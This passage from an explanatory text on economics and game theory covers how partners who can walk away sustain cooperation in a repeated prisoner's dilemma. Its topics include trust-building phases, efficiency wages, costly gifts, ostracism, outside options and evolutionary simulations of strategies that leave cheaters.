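With a *q* of 0.9, *v* can't be more than about 2.78. Everyone starts in the pool, so this limits how well the average player can do, however the society makes starting again unattractive. The trust-building phase yields only 2.62 because it has to last a whole number of rounds. According to Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, Eeckhout (2006) found an uncomfortable way to recover some of the difference, in which new partners use an irrelevant characteristic such as skin colour to decide whether to start cooperating early.

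Two newcomers, Ana and Ben, would both gain if they agreed to skip the phase and cooperate immediately while everyone else kept to the old custom. Neither would want to cheat, because a cheat would have to go back to a pool full of slow starters. But if everyone made such agreements, a cheat could soon find another trusting partner, so the agreements would no longer protect anyone from being cheated.

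*自発的関係社会の経済学* describes a similar process in a version of the model where partners can talk before they play. Promises to cooperate from the start work at first, but as they become common, people begin to break them and the promises lose their effect. The book concludes that getting a whole society to keep its promises seems to require institutions such as private property and enforceable contracts.

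The comparison with full cooperation leaves out a victim's main benefit from leaving, which is escaping a bad partner, because it assumes everyone is honest. So none of this shows that a society would be better off if it stopped people from leaving. In simulations where strategies evolve and some players cheat, Graser and colleagues found more cooperation when players could leave than when they couldn't.

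### Which assumptions matter most?

The most important assumption is that nobody knows a new partner's past. *自発的関係社会の経済学* notes that if everyone had an accurate record of everyone else's behaviour, leaving would make little difference, and players would be in much the same position as in an ordinary repeated game. A record lowers *W* for cheats but not for honest newcomers, so newcomers would no longer be worse off because cheats are anonymous. The Malawian lender's fingerprints worked this way. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* shows that letters from former partners shorten the phase even though nobody can verify their contents.

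Leaving also has to be free and quick. In *Games with Costly Endogenous Separation*, Gutiérrez-Mielgo, Izquierdo Millán and Izquierdo Millán study what happens when leaving reduces a player's payoff. In the running example, a cheat who lost more than 2 each time he left would get less than 3 from hit-and-run, so he would do better to stay and cooperate. But an honest player might also lose payoff by leaving a cheat, which would make protective exit harder. If a player who leaves might have to wait for a new partner, the trust-building phase may not be needed.

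The calculation also assumes that everyone follows the same strategy. If some players start to cooperate earlier than others, the risk of meeting a bad partner next time can itself discourage cheating, and a mixed society can do better than a uniform one.

Players in the model never make mistakes or misread what a partner has done. If they did, a rule of leaving at the first defection would also end partnerships between honest players. For example, if Ana sometimes mistook a late delivery for a deliberate breach, she would leave honest partners and have to go through the phase again with others.

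Finally, nobody knows in advance when a partnership will end. Ben cooperates because he will probably still be trading with Ana next round. If he knew he was leaving the city for good tomorrow, he would have no future trades with her to lose, and he would do better to take the 5.

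## What makes losing a partner costly enough to deter cheating?

With the payoffs in the running example and a pair survival probability of 0.9, Ben stays honest with Ana only if starting again with someone else would leave him worse off by at least 2/0.9, or about 2.22. Two rounds of mutual defection at the start of every new partnership are enough to do this. Other things can also make a new partner worth less than the old one, but the loss then falls on different people.

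### Waiting for work

An employer who catches a worker shirking can often do little except fire him. A pay cut would make the job less worth keeping, so the worker would shirk again. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) argued that workers have no reason to fear being fired when there is full employment, because they can immediately get another job at the same wage.

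In the model, all workers are alike and working properly costs each of them the equivalent of *e* a year. A shirker saves *e*, but his employer catches and fires shirkers at a rate of *k* a year. Let *V* be what having the job is worth to him and *W* what being unemployed is worth. He works properly if

*e* ≤ *k*(*V* − *W*).

Shapiro and Stiglitz call this the no-shirking condition. It has the same form as the condition that keeps Ben honest, with the saved effort in place of the gain from cheating. Working out *V* and *W* from the state of the labour market turns it into a minimum wage:

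*w* ≥ *B* + *e* + (*e*/*k*)(*s*/*u* + *r*).

Here *B* is unemployment benefit, *s* is the rate at which jobs end through nobody's fault, *u* is the unemployment rate and *r* is the interest rate.

Suppose that effort costs a worker £10,000 a year, that employers take a year on average to catch a shirker, and that jobs otherwise last five years on average. The interest rate is 5% and there is no unemployment benefit.

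| Unemployment rate | Average time out of work | Lowest wage at which nobody shirks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 months | £20,500 |
| 10% | 6.7 months | £30,500 |
| 5% | 3.2 months | £50,500 |
| 2% | 1.2 months | £110,500 |

As unemployment approaches zero, the wage needed to deter cheating rises without limit. Unemployment arises without anyone planning it, because each firm tries to pay more than its rivals to give its workers something to lose. Once all firms pay the higher wage, no firm's jobs are better than another's, but firms hire fewer people, so workers fear the wait for another job.

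Nobody shirks in this equilibrium, so the unemployed haven't done anything wrong. They would work for less than the going wage, but no firm will hire them, because at a lower wage they would have too little to lose by being fired. Unemployment benefit helps them but also weakens the threat of dismissal. At a given unemployment rate, each extra pound of benefit adds a pound to the wage employers must pay. Firms therefore offer the smallest benefit the law allows, even if workers badly want insurance.

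Workers could instead deposit money and forfeit it if they shirked, which would be a sanction rather than exit. Many couldn't afford the deposit. Shapiro and Stiglitz worry more that the firm could keep the money by claiming that an honest worker had shirked, which outsiders would find hard to check. Pay that rises with seniority has the same flaw, since the firm can fire people just before the higher pay begins.

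Moving costs, skills that only one employer wants, or the fear of a bad record can also make a job worth keeping. Shapiro and Stiglitz expect unemployment to matter most in lower-paid work, partly because employers there look less closely at work histories.

Waiting would work for Ana and Ben too. Suppose everyone cooperates from the first round, but a player in the matching pool fails to find a partner in any given round with probability *u*, and earns 1 working alone. Cheating doesn't pay if

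*u* ≥ (*g* − *c*)/[*q*(*g* − *d*)].

With a *q* of 0.9, that is about 56%. At exactly this level, the average player gets 2.78 a round, the highest average possible when cheats can't be told apart from newcomers.

People may have to wait for a new partner even when potential partners are plentiful. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, point out that people who form lasting partnerships only within their own ethnic group or caste make new partners harder to find. That helps the partnerships they do form, but some of the harm falls on outsiders who would have been good partners.

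### Small first orders

New partners can also limit how much they put at risk. In Ghosh and Ray's model, each pair chooses a level of cooperation. A higher level gives both partners more but also makes cheating more tempting.

Suppose Ana and Ben can trade at a fraction of full size, which moves each payoff only that fraction of the way from 1 to its full-size value. At a fifth of full size, each gets 1.4 instead of 3 from mutual cooperation, and a cheater gets 1.8 instead of 5. If every new pair trades at a fifth of full size in the first round and 65% in the second, someone who starts again with a new partner loses 1.6 in the first round. They lose another 0.63 in the second, allowing for the 10% chance that the pair doesn't get that far. The total loss of 2.23 is just enough to keep Ben honest.

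The average payoff is again about 2.78, because partners can adjust the size of a trade until the loss from ending the partnership is about what is needed to deter cheating. Ghosh and Ray find that the quickest way to reach full cooperation starts with no cooperation at all, but other schedules can do equally well.

Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, describes the reduced payoff at the start of a relationship as a "bond". Nobody holds the money, unlike with the bond that Shapiro and Stiglitz discuss, so nobody gains by accusing an honest partner of cheating. But any two new partners would like to skip the reduced payoff, just as they would the trust-building phase, and it no longer deters cheating if every pair skips it.

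Kranton found that this temptation disappears if new partners are uncertain enough about how much the other values the future. Ghosh and Ray explain how by adding impatient people, who care only about today and always cheat. A patient person then has her own reason to start small, because a new partner may be impatient. Joel Watson had also studied partners who start small to find out whom they are dealing with, but Ghosh and Ray note that he took the value of leaving as given. In their model, that value depends on how everyone else treats newcomers.

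Suppose only three in ten people in the matching pool are patient. In a full-size first trade with a stranger, Ana has a 30% chance of gaining 2 over mutual defection and a 70% chance of losing 1. She would lose 0.1 on average, so she prefers to test the stranger with a first trade just large enough that an impatient partner would cheat and reveal himself. Another patient person would prefer the same, so no pair of patient strangers wants to skip the test. Ana needs 3.3 attempts on average to find a patient partner. Starting again therefore reduces her payoff by about 5.4, far more than the 2.22 required to deter cheating.

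Now suppose that nine in ten people are patient. A full-size first trade earns Ana 1.7 on average, so she and her new partner will want to start with one. But if everyone did, a cheater would lose only about 0.33 by starting again, so Ben could cheat Ana and look for another trusting stranger. Ghosh and Ray prove that a slow start that pairs willingly follow can exist only if the share of patient people is below some limit. When one exists, it is also the best the society can do under the circumstances.

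So having more trustworthy people around can make trust harder to sustain. The original version of the model, *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (1996), finds that adding patient people has a very different effect from making the patient people more patient. In the example, adding patient people reduces the loss from starting again, while making them more patient (raising *q*) increases it, because a good partnership is then worth more.

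All this leaves patient people worse off when they are three in ten of the population, averaging 2.46 a round instead of the 2.78 they could get in a society without cheats where every pair started slowly. But they can see what they get in return. Ghosh and Ray report that moneylenders in Pakistan give new clients a small "testing loan". A lender does this because he wants to know whether he will get his money back, not because he is making a sacrifice to uphold a custom.

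### Gifts worth less than they cost

Newcomers could also trade at full size from the first round if they first had to give each other something expensive. Ghosh and Ray describe a model of this by the economists Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod (1997), with engagement rings and lavish business dinners as examples. Each gift has to cost the giver more than it is worth to the recipient. If two partners swapped gifts worth exactly what they had paid, starting a new partnership would cost them nothing.

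In the running example, suppose new partners each give the other a present that costs 3 and is worth 0.75 to the recipient. Each is then 2.25 worse off, which is enough to deter cheating.

A more valuable present could attract a different kind of cheat. A present that cost 6 and was worth 3.75 to the recipient would also leave each partner 2.25 worse off. But if partners exchanged presents at the same moment, Ben could bring nothing, keep the present he received, and move on when his new partner refused to cooperate. He would get 4.75 a round, much more than he gets from honesty, whereas with the cheaper present he would get only 1.75. A useless gift is therefore safer, much as a slow start is safer than a deposit that an employer can pocket.

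Both partners pay for the presents, including someone who needs a new partner because the last one died. The jeweller and the restaurant get the money, but they use gold, food and labour to make things that the recipient values at less than they cost. Any two newcomers would also be better off agreeing to skip the presents while everyone else kept giving them, so the custom has the same weakness as a slow start among people who are all patient.

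### A few people who start late

In the examples so far, everyone who wants a lasting partnership starts it the same way. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found that a society can do better if people start differently. In their example, early cooperators cooperate from the first round, while late cooperators defect in the first round and cooperate after that. Both kinds leave if one partner cooperated and the other defected.

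The payoffs are 60 for cheating a cooperator, 55 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for the victim. Each player has a 95% chance of surviving a round, so *q* is about 0.90. Two early cooperators get 55 each per round, for about ten rounds on average. Two late cooperators get 0 in the first round and 55 afterwards, averaging about 49.6 per round. When an early cooperator meets a late one, the early cooperator gets −1, the late one gets 60, and they part.

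Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara report that the two kinds earn the same when about 88% of the players in the pool are early cooperators. (Solving their equations with these numbers gives slightly under 90%.) If early cooperators become more common, late ones do better because they find more victims, and the late cooperators' share grows again. If early cooperators become slightly less common, late ones do worse. But if the early share falls below about half, early cooperators lose so much to late ones that they die out.

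Both kinds of player in the mixed society average about 54.4 a round. In the best population where everyone follows the same strategy, each new pair has to defect for one round, and the average is 49.6. The mixed society does better because roughly four in five new pairs consist of two early cooperators, who don't waste any rounds defecting.

Mixing people who start at different times makes new partnerships riskier, which gives people with good partners a reason to keep them. Anyone who cheats an honest partner goes back to a pool where about one stranger in ten will cheat a cooperator at once. Starting again means losing about 6.5 on average, more than the roughly 5.5 needed to deter cheating for a gain of 5.

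Early cooperators are exploited when they meet a late one, while late cooperators lose a round of cooperation when they meet each other. Since both kinds earn the same on average, nobody gains by switching. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara stress that the players are otherwise identical, so the late cooperators need not be impatient or worse people. Societies with more kinds of late cooperator can do better still, because the added kinds exploit one another as well as the early cooperators, and equal payoffs then require a larger share of early cooperators.

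The benefit depends on the payoffs. In this example, cheating adds only 5 to a payoff of 55. In the running example, it adds 2 to a payoff of 3, and with a *q* of 0.9, players who defect for two rounds earn more than players who defect for one, whatever the share of each, so the one-round defectors disappear.

### When other people know

All of these arrangements burden honest newcomers because nobody can tell them from cheats. A group that knows who cheated can refuse to deal with that person and welcome everyone else. The cheat then loses more than one partner, but the people who exclude him may lose something as well.

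*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) tells a parable about a tribe whose members can hunt together or fish. The more people hunt, the more meat there is for each of them, but the hunters share their meat with those who stay behind to fish, so everyone fishes. The elders decide to drive out anyone who avoids the hunt. The next day a strong man named Uurguu stays behind. He argues that the others should forgive him because they will have less meat without him, but they expel him anyway.

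In the model, Uurguu's argument fails because a member who spares him faces expulsion alone, while the whole group shares the benefit of his hunting. Every round begins with a vote in which any member can expel any other for that round. Those who remain then choose whether to cooperate. Members expel anyone who defected, and also anyone who failed to vote against a defector when he should have.

The threat of expulsion can sustain cooperation even if everyone knows when the game will end, knowledge that would normally destroy cooperation from the start. Everyone will defect in the last round, so a larger group benefits nobody and members lose nothing by expelling a cheat. This makes the threat of expulsion credible in the round before, so people cooperate to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

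The threat of expulsion only just works, because in the last round members don't care whether they expel someone. If expelling a cheater directly made them even slightly worse off, they wouldn't do it, and cooperation would break down. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that a slight pleasure in punishing wrongdoers solves this problem, even if it's too weak to stop members from cheating themselves.

Expulsion here is also a sanction, because it leaves the outcast worse off than he would be in a group where everyone defects. He loses things that even defectors share, such as the tribe's fishing lake. He would be much harder to control if he could fish just as well elsewhere.

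Exclusion can also protect bad rules. In another of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples, six people play two rounds. Each gets 25 in a round where they all follow a bad custom and 100 in a round where they all abandon it. Someone who abandons it alone in the first round gets 40, but the others then expel him, and he gets −150 in the second round instead of 100. So everyone follows the custom in the first round and ends up with 125, instead of the 200 they would get if they all abandoned it from the start. One of their examples of such a custom is refusing to hire black workers.

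Everyone in a small tribe knows who shirked, but people in a large group learn this only if someone tells them. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if a large group contains even a few bad types, its members can't sustain cooperation without communicating. Warning others about a cheater is harder when cheaters can change their names.

In their paper on cheap pseudonyms, Friedman and Resnick studied players who meet a new partner in each round. Everyone can see how a pseudonym has behaved, but anyone can take a new one for free. Cheats can therefore return as newcomers, and people who treat newcomers well also treat those cheats well. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from established players until they have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement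 can do much better.

Honest newcomers still start at a disadvantage, but only once for each name rather than with each new partner. If Ana dies, Ben can take his good record to his next partner, whereas in the society of strangers he would have to start from nothing. But he loses this benefit if a mistake ruins his record or if he changes his name for an innocent reason.

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to spare newcomers from distrust. A site could charge a fee for each new name, which would let people trust newcomers but keep out those who can't afford it or would gain little by joining. It could also give each person one free name that can't be replaced, and they describe how encryption could prevent anyone from linking the name to its owner. A cheat then couldn't escape his record by changing names, and honest people could stay anonymous.

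Names may help sustain cooperation even when nobody can check them. *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2008) studies two communities whose members meet at random, see only the results of their own meetings, and can state any name they like before each game. The members can still sustain cooperation in equilibrium. This result shows only that cooperation is possible, and it doesn't mean that people can trust a stranger just by asking his name. Players in Deb's model also can't choose to stay with a good partner.

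### A better offer elsewhere

So far, Ben's prospects after leaving have depended on how other people treat newcomers. He might also have an option that doesn't depend on them, such as a family farm or a standing job offer. *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options* (Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda, 2009) studies how such an option changes a partnership like his.

In one example, a player gets 9 for cheating a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for being cheated. Ana can leave after any round and receive 6 per round forever. Ben can't leave, and he gets nothing after she goes. Both players value a payoff in the next round at 0.6 times the same payoff now.

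If Ana couldn't leave, she would cooperate as long as this discount factor was at least (9 − 7)/(9 − 1), or one quarter, so 0.6 would be more than enough. But because she can leave, she can get 6 a round elsewhere instead of the 1 from mutual defection. This raises the threshold to (9 − 7)/(9 − 6), or two thirds, so 0.6 is now too low. Steady cooperation is worth 7/(1 − 0.6) = 17.5 to her, while cheating Ben and leaving is worth 18, because she gets 9 now and 6 a round from then on.

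If Ana's outside option is worth 6, she won't leave a partner who cooperates, because staying is worth 7. But she will cheat, because she loses too little if Ben leaves. She stays honest only if her outside option is worth no more than about 5.67. Unemployment benefits similarly make the no-shirking condition harder to meet, because workers lose less when they are fired.

Now suppose that Ana doesn't know what offer she will get. After each round, she has an equal chance of an offer of 7.5 or 4.5 a round for ever. The average is still 6. While Ben cooperates, she turns down 4.5 and waits for 7.5. Let *X* be the value of her prospects just before she learns which offer has come. Then

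*X* = ½ × 7.5/(1 − 0.6) + ½ × (7 + 0.6*X*),

which gives about 18.39. Cooperating now is worth 7 + 0.6 × 18.39, or about 18.04.

If she cheats instead, Ben will defect from then on. Waiting for the good offer while getting 1 a round would give her only about 17.46 in total, so she does better to take whichever offer comes first, for an average of 18. Cooperation is therefore now slightly better than cheating, although the average offer hasn't changed.

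The uncertainty helps because if Ana has been honest, she can turn down a poor offer and wait with a good partner. After cheating, she has to take the poor offer or put up with mutual defection. The offers have to differ enough for this to matter. If the better one were below 7, she would never take it while Ben cooperated, and the result would be the same as with a fixed offer of 6. In this example, cooperation requires the offers to be at least about 1.47 above and below the average.

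But the partnership doesn't last long. Ana leaves as soon as an offer of 7.5 arrives, which takes two rounds on average, and Ben then gets nothing. If good offers were rarer, she would stay longer. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda show that cooperation can then last almost indefinitely for suitable discount factors.

She also mustn't know exactly when the good offer will come. If she and Ben knew it would arrive after the tenth round, they would both defect in that round. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first.

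The effect is weaker when both players can receive offers. Ben might then leave for a good offer when Ana has only a poor one, so she can no longer count on having him while she waits.

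## Does cooperation evolve among agents that leave when cheated?

So far, Ana and Ben have decided whether to cheat by working out what they would lose. In evolutionary models, each player instead follows a fixed strategy. When a strategy earns more than others, it spreads because the players who use it have more offspring or imitators. Occasionally a mutant appears with a different strategy, which tends to spread if it earns more than the others and usually dies out if it earns less.

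In the running example with a *q* of 0.9, universal defection and cooperation after two rounds of trust-building are both equilibria. The equilibrium calculations in the earlier sections don't show which one a society would reach, or how long it would stay there once mutants started to arrive. A simulation can show both, although the answer depends on which strategies the modeller includes and how often mutants appear.

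### Contests between strangers

In *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, Schuessler (1989) ran an early contest in which players could leave their partners after every game. The players had no memory and no reputations, and nobody could trace a defector. Schuessler wanted to know whether a large, anonymous market society of egoists could be stable, and he found that cooperation could emerge among them. One of his strategies, CONCO, always cooperates and leaves any partner who defects.

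Hit-and-run has a weakness in such a society. When two CONCO players meet, they stay together and leave the matching pool. A hit-and-run player returns to the pool after every round and increasingly meets others like himself. Suppose only one in five players in the pool is a cooperator. With the payoffs of the running example, a hit-and-run player then gets 5 a fifth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.8. A cooperator is cheated in several rounds before she finds another cooperator, but with a *q* of 0.9 she still averages about 2.14.

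Schuessler's result might have depended on the few strategies he chose. In *Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, EdK-Group added strategies that stay with a defector and try to reform him, and others that try to exploit how the search for partners unfolds. The group still found a good deal of cooperation.

Viktor Vanberg and Roger Congleton's *Rationality, Morality, and Exit* (1992) describes the same kind of behaviour as moral. Its "moral" strategy never defects and leaves when a partner cheats, and it did well in simulated contests. Unlike Gauthier's constrained maximiser, it doesn't have to be a good judge of strangers. It cooperates with every stranger at first, and each cheater can exploit it for only one round.

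### Walking away

In earlier models where individuals moved regardless of how others treated them, moving gave defectors an advantage, so biologists had reason to doubt that mobility would help cooperators. The psychologist Athena Aktipis wondered whether cooperators would do better if individuals moved only after a bad experience. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) describes the model she published in 2004, in which "Walk Away" players always cooperate and move elsewhere when a partner defects. These players did better than every other strategy in the model, including tit-for-tat, even though they couldn't spot defectors in advance and didn't remember them afterwards.

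Defectors did better than cooperators only when finding a new partner was easy. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar had found the same in 1993, but they concluded that mobility restricts cooperation. Aktipis attributes the disagreement partly to method and partly to how partnerships end. Enquist and Leimar's pairs broke up at a maximum length even if neither partner would have left, whereas hers could continue until one partner left or something separated them. A time limit reduces what cooperators gain by finding each other, so it isn't surprising that they did worse under one.

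*Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (Aktipis, 2011) applies the same rule to groups. Cooperators contribute to a common pool that benefits every member equally, and each individual leaves a group if too few of the others contribute. Wandering defectors dominate at first, but groups of cooperators last longer and grow, and eventually cooperators become more common. Cooperators win under most of the conditions Aktipis tried, even if they tolerate some defectors, provided they leave groups in which defectors are the majority.

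A rule this simple could work for animals with very small brains. Aktipis mentions water striders, insects whose females move away from aggressive males, which appears to limit those males' success. People are harder to model because they may stay with someone who treats them badly out of attachment, fear, or lack of a better option. In later simulations, Walk Away did less well as errors became more common and as the population became sparser, which made lost partners harder to replace.

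### How leaving brings cooperators together

Aktipis attributes the success of Walk Away to assortment, meaning that cooperators meet each other more often than they would if pairs formed at random. But her players also moved through space, and space alone can help cooperators cluster. In *Leave and let leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) isolated the decision to leave. They use the term "conditional dissociation" when that decision depends on how the partner behaved.

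Each player in the model either always cooperates or always defects. A player also has one rule for whether to stay with a partner who cooperates and another for whether to stay with one who defects, which makes eight possible strategies. Players without a partner meet at random. Newcomers replace players who die, and they copy existing players in proportion to those players' payoffs. The main simulations had 400 players, and one newcomer in twenty was a mutant with a strategy picked at random from the eight.

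The outcome depended on how long players lived. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation nearly disappeared when they lived for fewer than about 8 rounds on average. When they lived for more than about 30, it became common even if everyone started as a defector. At lifespans in between, such as 20 rounds, the population could settle into either state and occasionally switched.

In a run that began with naive cooperators, who stay with anyone, defectors who stayed with cooperators but left other defectors soon invaded. They did extremely well until few naive cooperators were left to exploit. Cooperators who leave defectors could then take over, because they lost only one round to each defector and formed lasting partnerships with each other. Cooperation does not last if everyone always stays or everyone always leaves, so leaving has to depend on the partner's behaviour.

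The same reasoning can be applied to the running example, with a *q* of 0.9. Let *a* be the share of players in the matching pool who cooperate and leave defectors, and let the rest be defectors. Two cooperators stay together for ten rounds on average and earn 30 each, while a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 and leaves after one round. A cooperator's average payoff per round is therefore

30*a* / (10*a* + 1 − *a*).

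A defector is back in the pool after every round, so he averages

5*a* + (1 − *a*).

The two averages are equal when *a* is about 7% or 40%. Between those values, cooperators earn more and spread. Above 40%, defectors find so many victims that they earn more and spread instead. The population settles at 40%, with both kinds averaging about 2.61.

At that point cooperators are a minority in the pool, but they make up 76% of the whole population, because most of them are in lasting partnerships and out of the pool. At any given moment, a cooperator has an 87% chance of having another cooperator as a partner, compared with 40% for a defector. Agents don't choose partners on sight, so this difference comes entirely from which partnerships last.

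If cooperators fall below 7% of the pool, they find each other too rarely and die out. In the simulations, mutation probably helped them past this kind of barrier by continually adding a few more. Izquierdo and colleagues found that when one newcomer in twenty was a mutant, players had to live about 38 rounds on average for cooperation to arise from every starting point. With one mutant in a hundred newcomers, they had to live 182 rounds, and with one in a thousand, more than 1,000.

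This is different from deterring cheats, because a quarter of the population in the running example defect all their lives and do as well as everybody else. A newcomer would have no selfish reason to prefer honesty. Leaving only protects others from people who don't have a good partner, but it can deter those who do. If Ben cheated an honest partner, he would swap a partnership worth 3 a round for a pool worth 2.61. He can be deterred as long as the pool is worth no more than about 2.78.

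### Does the option to leave increase cooperation?

Players in *Leave and let leave* defect with everyone or with no one, so they can't retaliate against a cheater, only leave. Graser and colleagues compared leaving with a world in which people can't leave but can retaliate, which is the comparison needed to find out what leaving adds.

In their game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the partner gains *b*. The four payoffs are therefore *g* = *b*, *c* = *b* − 1, *d* = 0 and *l* = −1. After each round, a pair breaks up for outside reasons with probability 1 − *q*, and the matching pool is again anonymous.

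Graser and colleagues let mutation build the strategies instead of choosing a list of them. Each strategy is a small machine. In each of its states it cooperates, defects or leaves, and the partner's last move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states. It takes three to defect once, then cooperate, and leave if the partner defects after that. Mutations can turn any machine into any other in a finite number of steps, and machines with enough states can approximate any conceivable strategy as closely as one likes.

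Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players, with and without the option to leave after any round. On average, there was one mutation for every 250 times that a successful strategy replaced another. They ran both versions for benefits from 1 to 6 and values of *q* from 0.01 to 0.95. For every combination, there was at least as much cooperation when players could leave, and averaged over all combinations there was 42% more.

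They warn against reading much into the 42% figure, because it depends on their decision to stop at a benefit of 6. The difference would have been larger if they had stopped at 5, and a little smaller if they had gone on to 7. The figure is also relative, so a rise from 30% to about 43% cooperation would be a 42% increase. The direction is more informative than the size, especially as it held across the whole range and with other ways of generating mutants.

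### Cooperation that keeps collapsing

No population in these simulations stays cooperative forever, whether or not its members can leave their partners. Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat. Nobody defects, so nobody retaliates, and a mutant who always cooperates does as well as the rest. Such mutants can therefore take over by chance. A player who always defects can then exploit the entire population, and cooperation collapses. Graser and colleagues call this an indirect invasion, because the first mutant has no advantage over the others but allows the second to invade. The same can happen in a population of players who leave cheats. While there are no cheats, players who would stay with one do just as well, and they can take over by chance.

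The average level of cooperation therefore depends on how long cooperation lasts before each collapse and how long it takes to return. The option to leave makes cooperation last longer and return sooner.

When players cannot leave, a population of defectors can recover if, by chance, mutants spread who would cooperate if their partner did so first. Another mutant can then profit by cooperating first, but only if partnerships last long enough to make up for the initial loss. When players can leave, the population can also recover another way. A mutant who defects and leaves does no worse than anyone else in a population where everybody defects. If such mutants take over by chance, the population can be invaded by players who defect once, stay, and then cooperate with anyone else who stayed. This works for any value of *q*, and in the simulations populations escaped from universal defection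 sooner when leaving was possible.

### Leaving a cheat or hitting back

How long cooperation lasts depends on how honest players respond to cheats. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that both defect in the first round with a new partner and cooperate from the second round on. If cheated, a retaliator defects for as long as the pair lasts, while a leaver leaves. The cheats they face always defect and never leave.

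When cheats are rare, retaliators control them better than leavers do. A retaliator loses one round to a cheat and then keeps him in a partnership where he gets nothing, whereas a leaver frees the cheat to exploit someone else. But as cheats become common, a freed cheat mostly finds other cheats, while leavers find each other and stay together. Graser and colleagues use the example of a benefit of 3 and a *q* of 0.8, which gives the following average payoffs per round.

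| Share of cheats | Leavers | Cheats among leavers | Retaliators | Cheats among retaliators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

A lone cheat earns almost three times as much among leavers as among retaliators, but still less than an honest player. When half the population are cheats, leavers out-earn them by a wider margin than retaliators do. Leavers then have an honest partner 74% of the time, and cheats have one 26% of the time. In a population of half retaliators and half cheats, both have an honest partner 50% of the time, because nobody leaves and pairs stay random.

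Leavers can also recover from a much smaller share of the population than retaliators can. With these numbers, leavers earn more than cheats as long as they make up at least about 5% of the population, while retaliators need to make up 12.5%.

This matters for the indirect invasions, in which some honest players lose the ability to respond to cheats and then a cheat appears. If the other honest players are leavers, they leave the cheats and settle with partners who cooperate. The defenceless players stay with any cheat they meet and do badly, so selection removes more of them before they can cause cooperation to collapse. But leavers have this advantage over retaliators only if mutants arrive often enough for leavers, defenceless players and cheats to be present together. If mutations are so rare that each new strategy has taken over or died out before the next one appears, leavers and retaliators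 are equally easy to undermine.

Graser and colleagues also put leavers and retaliators into the same population. After being cheated, a retaliator stays with the cheat and gets nothing until something separates them. A leaver finds a new partner, who may also be a cheat. Retaliating is better only if the pool contains too many cheats for the search to be worthwhile. Graser and colleagues prove that whenever there are that many cheats, the cheats are already doing better than both leavers and retaliators. On every path that ends in cooperation, leavers do better than retaliators throughout.

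If Ana can find another partner, she usually loses little by being unable to punish a cheat. But the simulations assume that she loses nothing by leaving and that nobody makes mistakes, so she never misjudges an honest partner.

### More cooperation, but never from everyone at once

Players who can't leave their partners sometimes all cooperate from the first round, but Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara proved that strangers who are free to leave can't. Their proof may seem to conflict with the results above.

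The proof concerns the best that a society could sustain, whereas the simulations measure average cooperation over time, including the long stretches when nobody cooperates. Suppose one population cooperates fully 40% of the time, another cooperates at a level of 80% for 70% of the time, and both defect otherwise. The first averages 40% cooperation and the second 56%. In the simulations by Graser and colleagues, being able to leave lowers the maximum level of cooperation but makes cooperation easier to reach and, in many cases, harder to destroy. Even under the most favourable conditions they tried, average cooperation was only 78.5%.

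The populations in *Leave and let leave* are subject to the same limit, but meet it in another way. Their cooperators cooperate from the first round, but the pool also contains defectors, who have the same effect as the trust-building phase. In the running example, the average payoffs are almost equal, at 2.61 a round in the mixed population and 2.62 with two rounds of trust-building. Payoffs are less evenly shared in the mixed population, though, because a cooperator looking for a partner may get 0 several times in a row while the defectors it meets get 5.

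### Refusing to play at all

Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, add exiters, who avoid being cheated by not dealing with anyone, to a population of cooperators and defectors. An exiter takes a small, certain payoff whoever the partner is. Exiters differ from the agents discussed so far because they don't wait to see how a partner behaves before opting out.

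In the simplest version, two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets between 1 and 2 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs in the game are 0. Exiters stay out of the game and get a small, certain payoff. If players meet at random and only once, exiters take over, however small that payoff is. Defectors drive out the cooperators and then get nothing from each other, so even an exiter with a payoff of 0.01 does better. Once everyone is an exiter, a lone cooperator has nobody to cooperate with, so the population stays that way.

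Universal defection can't last, because staying at home is better than earning nothing. If the game is repeated for enough rounds, cooperators who respond to how their partners behave can do better than both defectors and agents who stay at home. Shen and colleagues conclude that in a population where anyone can meet anyone, exit supports cooperation only if something else, such as repetition or reputation, already makes cooperation possible.

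They also place the players on a grid, where each plays with four neighbours and tends to copy those who earn more. Here exit mostly produces cycles. Defectors spread among cooperators, exiters replace the defectors once there are few cooperators left to exploit, and cooperators then spread among the exiters until defectors return. All three kinds survive over a wide range of payoffs, but exiters take over if the certain payoff is more than about half the payoff from mutual cooperation.

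A few combinations lead to full cooperation, some of them unexpectedly. When the certain payoff is fairly high, raising the reward for defection to nearly twice the reward for cooperation can wipe out the defectors. Players who face so much cheating exit, which leaves the defectors with nobody to cheat, and the few surviving cooperators take over the grid. But the cooperators could easily have died out first. On other kinds of network, the swings can grow until the exiters disappear and defectors win, even when the payoffs seem to favour exiting.

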